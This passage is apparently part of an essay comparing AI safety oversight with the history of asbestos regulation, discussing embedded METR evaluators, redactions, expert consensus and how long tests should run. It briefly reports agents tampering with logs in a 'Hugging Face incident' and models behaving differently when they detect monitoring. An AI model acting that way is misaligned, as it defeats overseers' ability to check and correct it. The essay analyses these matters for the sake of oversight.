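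Outside scrutiny is also better than it was for asbestos companies. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside their companies might act against the companies' wishes, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. In their summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

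Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to employees'. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. No outside scientist had such rights at Johns-Manville or Turner & Newall in the 1930s.

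Some doubt that this is enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, that METR has too few staff, and that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

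Oversight is not much use unless the overseer has both independence and authority. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can embarrass a company but cannot fine one or order it to stop. But METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it is too close to the company to criticise it. British asbestos inspectors, by contrast, had legal powers but seldom used them.

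Asbestos also had substitutes, and as they improved, a ban became easier to accept. But the ability that makes an AI model dangerous is often the one customers want. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. Society might lose much more by giving up that ability than it did by replacing asbestos roofing sheets, and the companies most willing to give it up might lose business to others.

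The Future of Life Institute argues that AI tools short of superintelligence could provide many of the benefits people hope for. This claim about substitutes may well be right for many uses, but it is difficult to test because nobody knows exactly what superintelligence would add. The asbestos industry's demand for evidence about substitutes was reasonable in the 1980s, and it is reasonable to ask for the same evidence about AI tools.

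Asbestos controls partly worked, since severe asbestosis became less common in British factories. AI safeguards also prevent some harm. In the reply Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says Anthropic has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Outsiders cannot easily check that statement, but filters built for the purpose have very likely stopped some misuse.

Finally, an AI agent may change its behaviour when it detects monitoring, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. An asbestos fibre is equally dangerous whether or not an inspector is present, and dust does not adapt to better ventilation. In this respect AI is a harder problem than asbestos, so the asbestos record probably makes containment look easier than it will be.

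The same responsiveness has an advantage, because developers can train a model to behave better, which nobody could do with a mineral. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the company can also withdraw it in a day, while asbestos roofs stay in place for generations. This advantage disappears if the weights are public or if an agent causes damage that nobody can undo. Anthropic recognises this by considering reversible and irreversible threats separately.

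### Making an expert consensus informative

The signatories of the 2025 statement would lift their ban once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe, and developers already cite outside reviewers who agree with their ratings. The value of such agreement depends on how the experts reached it. METR and Anthropic agreed in October that the risk from misalignment was low, but METR's main reason was that the models were not capable enough to do great damage. That reason weakens as models become more capable. A survey that recorded only whether each considered the risk low would count them as agreeing and omit METR's reason, which is the most useful part of its answer.

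Asbestos companies paid for much of the early research on their own product, which raises the question of who funds research on containing AI. Anthropic's stated criteria for independent evaluators exclude those who hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These rules are sensible for individual evaluators, but they do not address a field in which most researchers work for developers, used to work for them or hope to. Experts from such a field could sincerely agree and still share the same blind spots, as the hygienists of the 1940s did. It would help if some of the experts had careers that did not depend on the answer, and if governments paid for some of the research.

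Researchers' right to publish matters at least as much as who funds them. Industry funded good asbestos research as well as bad, and the greater damage came from contracts that let sponsors withhold results. A consensus is more informative if researchers can publish unfavourable findings without permission and say openly what they had to leave out. METR's redaction statements are a good model for this. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. That would reduce reliance on what each company chooses to disclose.

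Experts should also specify which harms they have tested for. In 1938 a careful scientist could truthfully have said that low dust levels seemed to prevent severe scarring, and an employer could have taken this to mean that asbestos was safe. Similarly, a finding that one AI agent can't do serious damage alone doesn't show what a thousand communicating agents could do. If a model detects that it is being tested, its good behaviour is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The most informative tests would cover groups of agents, long tasks, use by contractors and partners outside the main product, and situations that models can't distinguish from ordinary work.

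How long a test needs to run depends on the harm. A few days may be enough to see whether agents break out of a test environment, but finding out whether models subtly distort research could take years of checking their work against results obtained without them. Long tests are difficult because models change quickly. Anthropic's August report covered its models up to 15 July, and METR's two reviews of it appeared 14 and 16 weeks after that date. By early December, AISI had published results on a newer model. Asbestos researchers could follow the same workers for 40 years because the mineral they had breathed stayed the same. AI evaluators would need either to show that findings about one model also apply to the next, or to persuade developers to wait until the tests are finished.
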